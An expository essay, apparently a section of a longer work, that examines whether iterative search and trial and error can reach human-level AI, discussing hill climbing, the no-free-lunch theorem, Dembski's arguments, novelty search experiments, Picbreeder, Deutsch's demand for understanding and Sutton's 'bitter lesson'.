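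Where the structure exists, Minsky saw a great advantage in hill climbing because the effort of finding the way up grows only in proportion to the number of things to adjust. Lengthening a string from 100 bits to 200 raises the number of guesses from about 100 to about 200, whereas trying every possible string would take 2^100 times as long. Gradient descent benefits from the same kind of structure, which helps explain how researchers can train models with billions of parameters.

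Minsky also described two ways hill climbing can fail. A climber may get stuck on a false peak, where every small change makes things worse though higher ground exists elsewhere. But he thought that for really difficult problems, the more basic trouble was finding any significant peak. In such problems, most small changes make no difference and a few make a very large one, so the landscape consists of plateaus separated by cliffs. He called this the "Mesa Phenomenon". The cut checkerboard has such a plateau, because the number of dominoes stops rising at 30.

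Dividing the hidden string into ten blocks of ten bits and counting only the completely correct blocks creates plateaus. A random string will nearly always score zero, and flipping one bit will nearly always leave it at zero. A searcher who doesn't know about the blocks will learn little from these scores. One who does can try the 1,024 settings of one block while leaving the others alone, then go on to the next, and finish in about 5,000 guesses. The two searchers have the same target and the same scoring rule, and differ only in what they know about the rule.

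Minsky doubted that hill climbing or any other single mechanism would be enough for an efficient and general problem-solver. He wrote that people rarely solve a tricky problem by a steady climb, and that an intelligent machine would probably combine many methods. But he also suggested that steady climbing at one level might look like sudden insight at a lower one. If he was right, Roitblat's insight problems may be less of an obstacle to gradual search than they seem. For example, a mathematician who slowly gets better at choosing diagrams may one day solve a puzzle suddenly.

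In *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky warned that when a problem is hard, telling whether one is getting closer may take nearly as much work as finding the answer. This is probably the best support for the steering argument in search theory, but it doesn't show whether human-level AI is such a problem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think that a theorem about search settles the matter. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all search methods do equally well when one averages over all possible problems. A problem here is a function f that gives every candidate a score. A search method, or algorithm, chooses an untried candidate on the basis of the candidates it has already tried and their scores. Write d for the list of scores an algorithm has obtained after m trials. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

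Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

The sum covers every possible way of scoring the candidates and gives each equal weight, so hill climbing does no better on average than random guessing. It doesn't even do better than hill descending, which always moves to the lowest score nearby even though the goal is to find the highest.

A small case shows why. The four strings of two bits are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible scorings. If the searcher tries 00 and it scores 1, eight of the 16 remain possible. In four of these 01 also scores 1, and in the other four it scores 0. The same is true of 10 and 11, so she has learned nothing about whether to stay close to 00 or move away.

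Most ways of scoring 100-bit strings are similarly jumbled, with each string's score unrelated to its neighbours' scores. Hill climbing finds the hidden string because counting correct bits is a very unusual way of scoring. On other scorings, including the deceptive one, hill climbing does worse than chance.

Wolpert and Macready said it was "certainly true" that the problems people actually face are not spread evenly over all possible problems, and they did not conclude that searching is useless. But they warned that structure in a problem is no reason to prefer a particular method unless the searcher knows something about the structure and chooses the method to suit it. Without that knowledge, the method may still work, but there is no assurance that it will. For the same reason, they thought that good results on a few sample problems are weak evidence of how a method will do on others.

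The theorem does support one version of the critics' case, because anyone who predicts that hill climbing will reach human-level AI needs to explain why the method suits the problem. That explanation would describe how changes affect the score, as the searcher's knowledge of the blocks did, but it doesn't have to define the target.

### Dembski's argument

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher best known for defending intelligent design, uses search theory to argue against human-level AI. In *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*, an undated essay written after the 2016 American election, he says that every success in AI consists of finding a target in a well-defined space, such as a good move in chess. He argues that a general intelligence would also have to work out which search method suited the situation, a task he calls a "search for a search".

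A chess program would often make illegal moves if the knight and the bishop swapped their ways of moving. Even a library of every specialised program would not be intelligent, he argues, because something would still have to choose among them. He compares this chooser to a homunculus, a little person inside the machine. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem and his own work with the engineer Robert Marks as evidence that there is no general solution to the "search for a search", the problem of finding a suitable search method.

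The essay claims only that human-level AI is unlikely. Dembski went further in a January 2024 series, summarised in Mind Matters (2024), arguing that "fundamental limits" stand in the way of human-level AI. Some of the essay's evidence is now out of date. It lists accurate translation among the things AI could not do, and it treats AI as a collection of separate programs, whereas people now use a single language model to translate, write code and answer medical questions.

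Dembski's more basic idea is that guidance has to come from somewhere. Mind Matters (2025) describes his illustration, in which someone looks for a hidden Easter egg while a guide calls out "warmer" or "colder". Dembski asks how the guide knows, and holds that finding the right guidance is at least as hard as finding the egg. He calls this the conservation of information.

For a hidden 100-bit string, there are 2^100 scores that count correct bits, one for each possible string, so picking the right score at random is exactly as hard as guessing the string. The computer can give a useful score only because it already has the answer. If human-level AI were like this, researchers would need help from somebody who already knew how to build it.

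But a signal can often guide a search without containing the answer. A metal detector beeps more loudly near a buried coin, although its builder didn't know where the coin was. She only needed to know how metal affects magnetic fields, which applies to any coin, wherever it is buried. AI researchers can likewise see that this year's system solves problems that last year's couldn't, without knowing how to build one that solves everything people can. The signal they use might still be incomplete or misleading, but that depends on the particular signal.

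Dembski could rightly reply that metal detectors were hard to invent, and that most devices one might build would find no coins. But people did invent them. His principle then amounts to the claim that a successful search relies on some prior fact about the world, and it doesn't follow that this fact must be a definition or design of the thing sought.

Dembski's use of the no-free-lunch theorem also proves too much. The theorem covers any procedure that chooses its next candidate from earlier results, including one that a person carries out. If it ruled out a general problem-solver, it would rule out human beings. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, similarly object that such theorems imply that general intelligence is futile, which contradicts experience. Dembski denies that people are machines, so he may think they have some source of insight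 that machines lack. If so, his conclusion rests on that belief, which the theorem does not support.

### Why real problems are not a random sample

The usual reply to arguments from the no-free-lunch theorem is that real problems are not a uniform sample of the possible ones. Rathmanner and Hutter say that assuming a uniform sample "seems absurd" in any real situation. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this reply on learning from data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. Under a related theorem for such learning, every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it hasn't seen, taken over all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

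Goldblum and colleagues measured structure by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. A short program can print a million zeros, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless data, from which nobody could learn anything. But when they used trained networks to compress the labels in ordinary collections of images and tables, the labels in most of them shrank far more than random labels plausibly could.

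Simple patterns in the world help a learner only if it tends to look for them, so researchers tested whether neural networks do. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into the shape of pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted correct labels more readily than random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was much more likely to continue a series of numbers in a simple way than in a complicated one. Even untrained language models with random parameters showed some preference for simplicity.

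A mathematical result also supports this side. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, showed that if simple problems are more probable than complex ones, some learners do better than others on average. A computer can only approximate their ideal learner. Still, the knowledge that Wolpert and Macready asked for may be as general as a preference for simple patterns.

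This evidence is mostly about training, the inner level of trial and error. It explains why one kind of network can learn many different things, but it doesn't show that researchers can get from today's designs to human-level AI by small improvements. Even if the data are full of simple patterns, there might be long stretches where small changes to a design don't improve it. The no-free-lunch theorem can't settle that either, because we can't use it to predict how well a search will do on any particular problem.

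In a 2026 paper that proposes specialised systems in place of AGI, Yann LeCun and his co-authors use the theorem for a narrower purpose. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they argue that no system could meet a definition of AGI that demands true generality, and that even the human brain covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already answered a similar argument by saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. His answer is enough to defend human-level AI as a target, because if people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, a machine can match them while failing at nearly all the rest.

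### Visible failures and repeated trials

Trial and error also requires that researchers can see the score and can guess more than once. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, applies these two conditions to AI alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people want. He agrees that trying designs and fixing what goes wrong succeeds in most technical fields. It fails when problems stay hidden, as when a company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages and they write software that fails silently. It also fails when the harm takes decades to appear, as with leaded petrol, or when the first attempt has to be right. He adds that in alignment people are still working out what they want, and that trial and error can't do this for them. Critics replied that fields differ by degree in how soon and how clearly failures show up, and that people can often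 restate a hard problem so that they can test small versions of it. Both conditions are probably easier to meet for ability than for safety, because a system that can't do a task often fails visibly and its makers can train another.

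## Does aiming at a distant goal lead the search astray?

The deceptive score for the 100-bit string was invented, but the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley think that real scores for ambitious goals often mislead in a similar way. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they argue that the stepping stones to a target, the intermediate results from which a searcher can reach it, often don't resemble it. A searcher who keeps only what most resembles the target would then discard those stepping stones.

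Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person puts a finger in each end and tries to pull them out. To free her fingers, she must first push them closer together. If she judged each move by how far apart it left her fingers, she would reject the only one that works.

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, also from 2011, Lehman and Stanley argue that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious. When a goal is easy, people can often work out the steps in advance and score those. When it is very distant, nobody knows the steps, so a score based on the goal gives little idea of where to go next. In the steering argument, the difficulty comes from the lack of a definition, but this difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on one. A perfect description of human-level AI might not help researchers recognise the systems that lead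 to it.

### A search that ignores the goal

Lehman and Stanley's alternative is novelty search, an algorithm that keeps candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Each round goes roughly as follows:

1. Make variants of the current candidates and run them.
2. Describe each one's behaviour with a few numbers, such as the position where a robot stopped.
3. Measure how far that behaviour is from the most similar behaviours seen so far, both among the current candidates and in an archive of earlier ones that were unusual when they appeared.
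4. Breed the next round from the most unusual candidates, and add any that are unusual enough to the archive.
5. Stop if a candidate has reached the goal.

The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance from its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

For example, if k is 2 and the two nearest earlier stopping places are 3 and 5 metres from where a robot stops, its novelty is 4. A robot that stops where many others have stopped has a novelty near zero, even if that place is right beside the goal.

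This is usually much quicker than trying every candidate in turn, because many different candidates behave in the same way. A thousand robots that drive into the same corner count as one behaviour. The robots in these experiments also start with very small neural networks, which grow over time, so the search tries simple behaviours before complicated ones. A two-legged robot can fall over in only a limited number of ways, and once the search has tried those, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

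Novelty search still depends on people who know something about the problem. They have to supply the test for whether a candidate has reached the goal, as in Simon's account of search, and decide which differences in behaviour matter. Lehman and Stanley described their maze robots by where each one stopped because they knew that the goal was a place.

### Robots in mazes

The experiments used a simulated robot with six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that detected the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. The task was to find a network that could drive the robot from the start of a maze to within five units of the goal in a fixed time.

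Lehman and Stanley tested three versions of the same evolutionary algorithm. One favoured robots that stopped close to the goal, another favoured those that stopped somewhere new, and a control chose robots at random. They ran each version 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

The medium maze had some dead ends near the goal. Both the goal-directed search and novelty search solved it every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the goal-directed search about 56,000. Random selection solved it in 21 runs. In the hard maze, a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 runs out of 40, and the goal-directed search in only three (a later passage in the paper gives four). Random selection solved it in four, so selecting robots by their distance to the goal worked no better in this maze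 than selecting them at random.

Novelty search also did better at getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its best walkers averaged 4.04 metres, against 2.88 metres for a search that favoured distance walked. Many of the searches for distance ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

Another team, Herel, Zogatova and colleagues (2022), repeated the maze experiments with a simpler evolutionary method in *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms*. They ran each search 50 times on the hard maze. The goal-directed search never solved it, and novelty search solved it 23 times. They also scattered items at random over the maze and rewarded a robot only for items that no other robot had collected first. That version solved the maze 35 times without measuring novelty. The advantage of exploring therefore doesn't depend on one team's program, though novelty search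 did much worse here than in the original experiment.

People designed these mazes to be deceptive, and a better measure of progress removes most of the difficulty. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) later placed invisible waypoints along the correct route and favoured robots that passed more of them. On the hard maze, this goal-directed search needed about 27,000 robots on average, compared with about 33,000 for novelty search. The original search had failed because straight-line distance was a bad measure of progress, and aiming at the goal did no harm once the measure was good. Lehman and Stanley could reply that only someone who already knows the route can place waypoints along it, and that nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal.

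### Breeding a skull by accident

Picbreeder is a website where people breed pictures. The site displays 15 images, the user picks the ones she likes, and the program makes 15 new ones by varying and combining the small networks that drew them. When she is happy with an image, she publishes it, and anyone else can breed new ones from it. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that by August 2010 users had published over 7,500 images and had bred 88% of them from images already on the site. A user typically tires after 10 or 20 rounds, but the average published image took about 151 rounds, spread over many people. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley later put the total at almost 10,000 images after seven years.

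The early ancestors of a good image often look nothing like it. The best-known example is a skull that users reached in 74 generations. Its ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, chosen by people who weren't trying to make a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a search that aimed at such an image could find it again. They used the same program and the same kind of network, but replaced the users with a formula that compared each image with the target, mostly by pixel brightness. They chose six images that had already appeared on Picbreeder and gave the program 20 attempts at each. Each attempt could last 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of 15.

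| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The one successful attempt at the eye took 4,840 generations. Even when the program reproduced an image, its network was larger than the original network, with two to four times as many parts for the two simplest images. Woolley and Stanley think this is because the program matched the target piece by piece, whereas users had kept images with a pleasing overall structure, such as symmetry, and built on that.

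The comparison is not quite fair to the goal-directed search, which had to find that exact skull, while Picbreeder users only had to find an image that somebody liked. Shuffling a pack of cards produces an order that will almost certainly never come up again, but it would be odd to conclude that the shuffler succeeded because she had no particular order in mind. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this point, and suggest that Picbreeder's real achievement may be regularly producing interesting images rather than producing any one of them.

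How much this matters for human-level AI depends on how many different designs would qualify. If a great many would, the target is more like "a face" than like one particular skull, and "face" was among the most common labels that Picbreeder users gave their pictures. But Picbreeder also provides some evidence against aiming at a general type of image. Woolley and Stanley report that users who arrived wanting a particular kind of image, such as a flower or a butterfly, often found the site frustrating, though they based this on experience with the site and not on a controlled test.

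The experiment also made two changes at once, introducing a target and replacing human judgement with a formula. Perhaps people aiming at a skull would have recognised useful ancestors that the formula rejected. Woolley and Stanley think that even a person could hardly breed the same skull from scratch. They argue that a more accurate formula would make matters worse, because the early ancestors of the eye don't look like an eye. This is a good argument against scoring by resemblance, but a progress signal can measure something other than resemblance. A piano teacher preparing a pupil to play a sonata may first judge the pupil's scales, which don't sound like a sonata. The waypoints in the maze worked the same way.

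Users' ratings seem to have been a weak progress signal of this kind. Secretan and colleagues found that a top-rated image had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for images in general. So a user who wanted a good image had some reason to start from a popular one. But most top-rated images had parents that weren't top-rated, so a site that deleted its less popular images would have lost most of its top-rated ones.

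### When novelty is not enough

Novelty search works badly when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so a robot could drive into the empty space around it. A robot could then count as new just by stopping at a different spot outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in 5 runs out of 100 and the goal-directed search in 2, a difference small enough to be chance. Lehman and Stanley don't claim novelty search is better in general, and they point out that it doesn't tend to improve a solution after finding one.

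One remedy is to use quality-diversity methods, which keep candidates that are both good and different from one another. MAP-Elites, for example, divides the possible behaviours into bins and keeps the best candidate in each. A slow hopping robot therefore survives until a better hopper appears, even if walking robots perform better. Another method compares each candidate's score only with the scores of the candidates that behave most like it.

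Combining the two aims can go wrong. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, gave examples in which a slight change to one candidate caused several existing methods to delete a very different candidate that might have been a useful stepping stone. They proposed a rule that prevents this. If f is a candidate's score and d is the distance between two behaviours, then x outranks y only when

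f(x) − f(y) ≥ d(x, y)

Under this rule, a candidate that scores 10 outranks one that scores 7 if their behaviours are no more than 3 apart. If they are further apart, the stronger candidate does not outrank the weaker one.

Meyerson and Miikkulainen tested the rule on artificial landscapes. In one, each candidate is a pair of numbers, and a child can take one number from each parent. The high-scoring regions form a series of claws, each with three toes. The diagonal toe has the highest score on its claw but is a dead end. To reach the next, higher claw, a search has to keep candidates at the tips of the other two toes and combine them. Over ten runs, a search guided by score alone reached an average best score of 2.55, and novelty search reached 6.49. A search that used the new rule for half its candidates and pure novelty for the other half reached 22.41.

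The new method's advantage shrank when the space of behaviours grew. When Meyerson and Miikkulainen stretched one dimension to a hundred times its previous length, the new method averaged 9.57 and novelty search 9.36, although a version that adjusted its own balance between score and novelty still reached 15.68. On a different landscape with 30 dimensions, the new method scored 2.79 and searching by score alone 2.71. Because the researchers built these landscapes to contain useful stepping stones, the results show that quality-diversity methods can exploit stepping stones where they exist, but not how common they are in real problems.

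Another remedy is to let a person guide the search. In 2013, Woolley and Stanley tested this with six people who had experience with evolutionary algorithms. The program displayed the paths of a few robots, and the user picked the promising ones. The user could then ask for ordinary offspring, a burst of novelty search starting from those choices, or a burst of goal-directed search to complete the task. On the hard maze, this method took about 7,500 robots on average, less than a quarter of what novelty search needed alone. Users made about 32 choices per run, and a run lasted less than seven minutes.

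The users could see the whole maze, which must have helped. But the search with waypoints had the correct route built into its score, and the users still needed far fewer robots than it did. Woolley and Stanley suggest that the users noticed other signs of promise that would be hard to write into a formula, such as a smooth path or the lack of pointless loops. If so, they were relying on tacit knowledge, as the cook does.

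### What follows for human-level AI

Lehman and Stanley's thesis gives the critics a stronger reason to say that the goal can't guide the search. Suppose researchers always build on whichever system performs most like a person. If the intermediate systems needed to reach human-level AI perform quite differently from people, researchers will discard those systems early, and a more accurate measure of human likeness will lead them to do so more reliably. Better definitions and benchmarks for the final goal would then not help much.

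The same evidence counts against the conclusion that nobody can reach the goal. Novelty search solved the hard maze in nearly every run because it ignored how close the robots were to the end. Woolley and Stanley also say that biological evolution reached human-level intelligence without aiming at it. So a critic who uses the thesis to argue that people can't steer toward human-level AI can't also claim that a search must be steered toward its goal to reach it.

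This gives only limited reason for optimism. Novelty search reached the end of the maze because walls limited where else a robot could go, and it failed 95 times out of 100 when two of the walls were missing. The space of possible AI systems may be more like the maze with missing walls. Novelty search also tried about 35,000 robots on the hard maze, and nobody can afford to train 35,000 of the largest language models to see which ones behave unusually. Researchers can try many ideas on small models, but what they learn may not carry over to large ones.

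It also isn't clear that present measures of progress in AI are deceptive. The goal-directed search solved the medium maze every time, though slowly. Someone who thinks better language models are a dead end is in effect claiming that AI research is like the hard maze, and needs evidence about language models to support that. The experiments with robots and pictures show that such dead ends are possible and that a rising score doesn't rule them out.

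The field as a whole may already search much as Lehman and Stanley recommend. Picbreeder users sometimes had their own aims, but the site had none, and a user could start from an image that someone else had bred for another reason. AI researchers have likewise spent decades on narrower problems such as translation, speech and games, and others have used the results for purposes the original researchers didn't have in mind. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games before researchers used them to train neural networks. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, began in 2017 as a way to translate between languages. Neither the chip engineers nor the transformer's designers needed a definition of human-level AI, because each group had a clear enough measure of success at its own task.

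Published papers and code serve as this field's archive, letting people return to ideas that first looked unpromising. The archive is less useful when companies keep their methods secret. The search also becomes less varied if most of the money goes to one kind of system and most researchers try to raise the same few scores. The thesis is therefore a better argument against having the whole field pursue one measure of human-level AI than against trying to build such AI.

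Research on open-endedness studies systems that keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. One system from this field, the Darwin Gödel Machine from 2025, starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software, and has the agent modify its own code. It stores the modified agents in an archive, so later versions can descend from an agent that wasn't the best of its time. It also scores the agents on programming tasks, which makes it closer to the quality-diversity methods than to pure novelty search. These scores don't show whether an agent that programs better is also a stepping stone to the other things people can do.

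## Must intelligence be understood before it can be built?

Novelty search can evolve a robot that solves a maze even though nobody planned its route or can explain how its network steers. David Deutsch thinks programmers can't produce a general intelligence this way, because they must explain how it works before they can write it. He argued this in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) published his shorter version.

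Deutsch is sure that intelligent machines are possible. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object as closely as one likes, and a brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does. But he thought that sixty years of work had brought nobody any closer to writing that program, because researchers had misunderstood what they were looking for. His argument runs roughly as follows:

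1. What sets people apart from apes and from all existing programs is that they create new explanations.
2. Nobody can specify this ability by describing what a program should output.
3. Nobody can detect it by watching a program, because its behaviour doesn't show how much of its knowledge came from its makers.
4. So programmers need a theory of how people create explanations before they can write a program that does it, or know that they have written one.

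Deutsch compared building a general intelligence without understanding it in detail to "expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough". But we can rule out flying skyscrapers because we know what flight requires and that adding floors doesn't provide it. Nobody understands the requirements for intelligence that well, so nobody can be as sure that better models aren't acquiring intelligence. Trial and error also involves testing different designs and keeping the ones that work best, which the comparison leaves out. Someone who selected structures by how long they stayed in the air would soon abandon skyscrapers for other designs.

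### Can anyone specify or test for creativity?

Deutsch contrasts a program that converts temperatures with one that explains dark matter, the unseen material astronomers infer from how galaxies move. A customer can check the first against a list of some correct outputs, such as 32 degrees Fahrenheit for 0 degrees Celsius. If she lists the acceptable explanations of dark matter, a program that prints one of them has created nothing, because she already had it. *Creative blocks*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Deutsch's essay, quotes his conclusion that the ability to create explanations "cannot be specified" in the way that other attributes of programs can.

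This is a good argument against lists, but the customer can give a test instead. She can ask for an explanation that fits the existing observations and correctly predicts some new ones. The test is incomplete, since any number of silly explanations fit the observations, and picking a good one takes judgement. Deutsch would say that the judge then needs the ability in question. He makes this point against evolutionary algorithms and the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Nobody can automate the judging, he says, without already having an intelligent program.

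The lack of an exact definition of human-level AI is a serious obstacle to evolving it on an unattended computer. It is less of an obstacle to a research community, because people already have human-level intelligence and can judge the results themselves. Physicists, for example, assess new theories without knowing how anyone comes up with them.

The point about watching a program is harder to answer. *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* reports Deutsch's view that no behavioural test for general intelligence exists, because observers can't tell how much of the knowledge was in the input and how much the program created. Teachers have this problem with a student who writes out a proof that she may have memorised. They can ask her about something that wasn't in the textbook, but when a program has been trained on most of the internet, it is difficult to know what wasn't in its training data.

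Researchers can try to control a model's training data. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of AI under the name TsviBT, suggested one such experiment in the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). Researchers would train a language model on text with every mention of angular momentum removed, then give it some examples and test whether it could answer questions about angular momentum. He later called the proposal confused. The researchers would have to decide which related ideas to remove as well, such as the cross product, a way of multiplying vectors that mathematicians made explicit only after physicists had worked extensively on angular momentum. Important concepts are spread across so much intellectual history that nobody can remove one cleanly.

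Still, some cases would be fairly clear. If a program explained something that had puzzled physicists for decades, its makers couldn't have given it the explanation. A sceptic might say the program had only rearranged ideas they did give it, but Deutsch rejects that objection when people make it about human inventors. He argues in Naval's *Deutsch Files III* that if every idea were a recombination of earlier ones, skyscrapers would contain nothing new since our ancestors were banging rocks together. He could in principle judge a program's idea to be new on the same grounds as an architect's.

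Deutsch's more recent remarks seem to allow for this. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his response to a test that Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed for a future model, GPT-8. Deutsch says that we can't test for general intelligence as we test software, and that we know people have it "by telling their story", which includes how they chose the problems that mattered to them. That standard is demanding, but it isn't a theory of how minds create explanations. If a person's history is enough to show that she is intelligent, a machine's might be too.

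### Growing what nobody understands

In the December 2008 blog post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people often make the mistake of trying to create an intelligence without understanding what intelligence is, and that real progress requires this understanding, according to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. A reader in the same thread objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform the alternatives even though nobody understands them.

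Events have mostly supported the reader's view, and Yudkowsky has changed his emphasis. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe present AI systems as grown rather than crafted. They say engineers understand the process that produces a model but not what goes on inside it. Yudkowsky still thinks this lack of understanding is disastrous, but his reason is now that people may build a powerful intelligence without it and be unable to control what they have built.

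In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than writing one that imitates an adult's. He didn't expect the first child machine to be good. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that this would go faster than evolution, since an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was happening inside the machine.

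Turing's plan requires some understanding, because somebody has to design a machine that learns. But a person can understand how something learns without understanding what it has learned. An engineer can explain every symbol in the one-line rule for gradient descent, but not how a model trained with it writes a sonnet. Deutsch's demand for understanding is ambiguous. It could mean that people must understand the finished mind, but Turing's plan shows how they might build one without doing so. It is more reasonable if it means that people must know which kinds of learning can produce a creator of explanations, and Deutsch thinks that nobody knows this. He says that regarding a mind as a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas is like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

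Deutsch accepts trial and error. He agrees with the philosopher Karl Popper that people learn everything by guessing and then criticising their guesses. But he wants researchers to guess at explanations of creativity, whereas Turing wanted them to try out designs for machines. The two can overlap, because a researcher who changes a design usually has some idea of why the change might help, and the result gives her some evidence about whether the idea was right.

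Language models directly test the premise that people must understand an ability before they can give it to a machine. Their makers can't explain in detail how a model translates a paragraph or finds a mistake in a program, yet models do both, so the premise is false for those abilities. Deutsch answers that these are the wrong abilities to consider. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists among the points of one of his talks that "progress in AI is not progress in AGI", and that as a program AI is the opposite of AGI. He argues in the 2012 essay that a program unable to break the constraints its makers set would lack creativity, which is a reason to see the two as opposites.

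This answer is consistent, but it weakens his case. The skyscraper comparison is persuasive because it relies on a rule that seems to hold throughout engineering, and language models are exceptions to that rule. He therefore needs a separate reason to think that creativity can't also emerge from a process its makers only partly understand. He argues that nobody can specify creativity or test for it, but that shows at most that people would have trouble recognising it.

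Another of Deutsch's arguments counts against him. He reasons that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, the recipe for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so researchers may lack only a single idea. But evolution produced those differences without having any ideas. Deutsch himself has suggested that creativity spread among our ancestors because it helped them copy one another's customs accurately, in which case natural selection wasn't favouring new explanations. He may also be too hopeful that a single idea would be enough, because the human differences work only in a brain that can already do what a chimpanzee's can, and nobody has written a program that can do that.

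### The bitter lesson

"The Bitter Lesson" (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, is the best-known modern defence of relying on learning. Researchers working on chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly tried to build in what people knew about the subject. Their systems did well at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook them by making better use of faster computers. Sutton concluded that researchers should build systems that can discover things as people do, rather than build in what people have already discovered.

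Someone still has to invent the general methods, as Benson-Tilsen points out, so some readers are wrong to infer from the lesson that only computing power matters. Researchers who follow the lesson spend less effort analysing chess and more working out how machines can learn, which is also a kind of understanding.

Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear success for his "bitter lesson". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people have written, not from the consequences of their own actions, and he doubted that they would lead to general intelligence. A person can therefore reject Deutsch's demand that a theory come first and still think that researchers are now building the wrong kind of system.

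### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, noticed that people took the first partial successes as a sign that the rest would follow. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, built on this with what he called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that a first success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that any later improvement counts as progress along it. His brother Stuart said that on this reasoning the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon.

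In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks also compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, and says that we surely won't get there on winged aircraft. Aircraft do fly higher as they improve, so altitude is a real measurement, but it stops being useful where the air is too thin to hold up a wing.

Brooks adds that two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, since nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compared with the pull of the Earth. A firework would not have proved that they could, and a sceptic who dismissed the idea would have been guessing, wrongly as it turned out. The fallacy is to treat early success as proof that an approach will reach its goal, and avoiding it leaves open whether the approach will succeed.

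Showing that a method has limits is also easier than showing that the people using it won't find another. Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who sees carriages pulled by one horse, then two, four and eight, and predicts that horses will eventually pull a skyscraper. He says vehicles kept getting more powerful, but only because people invented several other technologies. Most people who expect iteration to reach human-level AI would readily accept that it could get there in the same way, through a series of new methods.

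### How many ideas are missing?

Benson-Tilsen defines a general intelligence as something that has very large effects on the world by working out how to work things out. He thinks people will first make one by combining significant ideas about intelligence, such as gradient descent, search and probability distributions. He also thinks, though not very strongly, that some of the ideas needed are probably still missing. In his view, finding them depends on a few exceptional thinkers who often have to wait for one another's results. In 2023 he gave general intelligence a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years or so, with a median date around 2075, and called these figures little more than guesses.

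Some people argue that general intelligence is near because nothing obvious now stands in the way. Benson-Tilsen replies that a bridge holds weight because somebody designed it to, not just because nothing prevents it. An opponent might point out that animal breeders improve their herds without knowing much about a cow's biology. He answers that breeders start with animals that evolution has already refined, and that he would expect general intelligence much sooner if researchers were making variants of working copies of human brains.

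Another argument for an early date is that the computing power used for AI is growing far faster than in the past, so the field is passing quickly through the amounts that might be enough. He accepts this reasoning only if all the necessary inputs are growing. In his view, the supply of original thinking about intelligence is growing much more slowly, and adding people does little to speed up discoveries that must come one after another.

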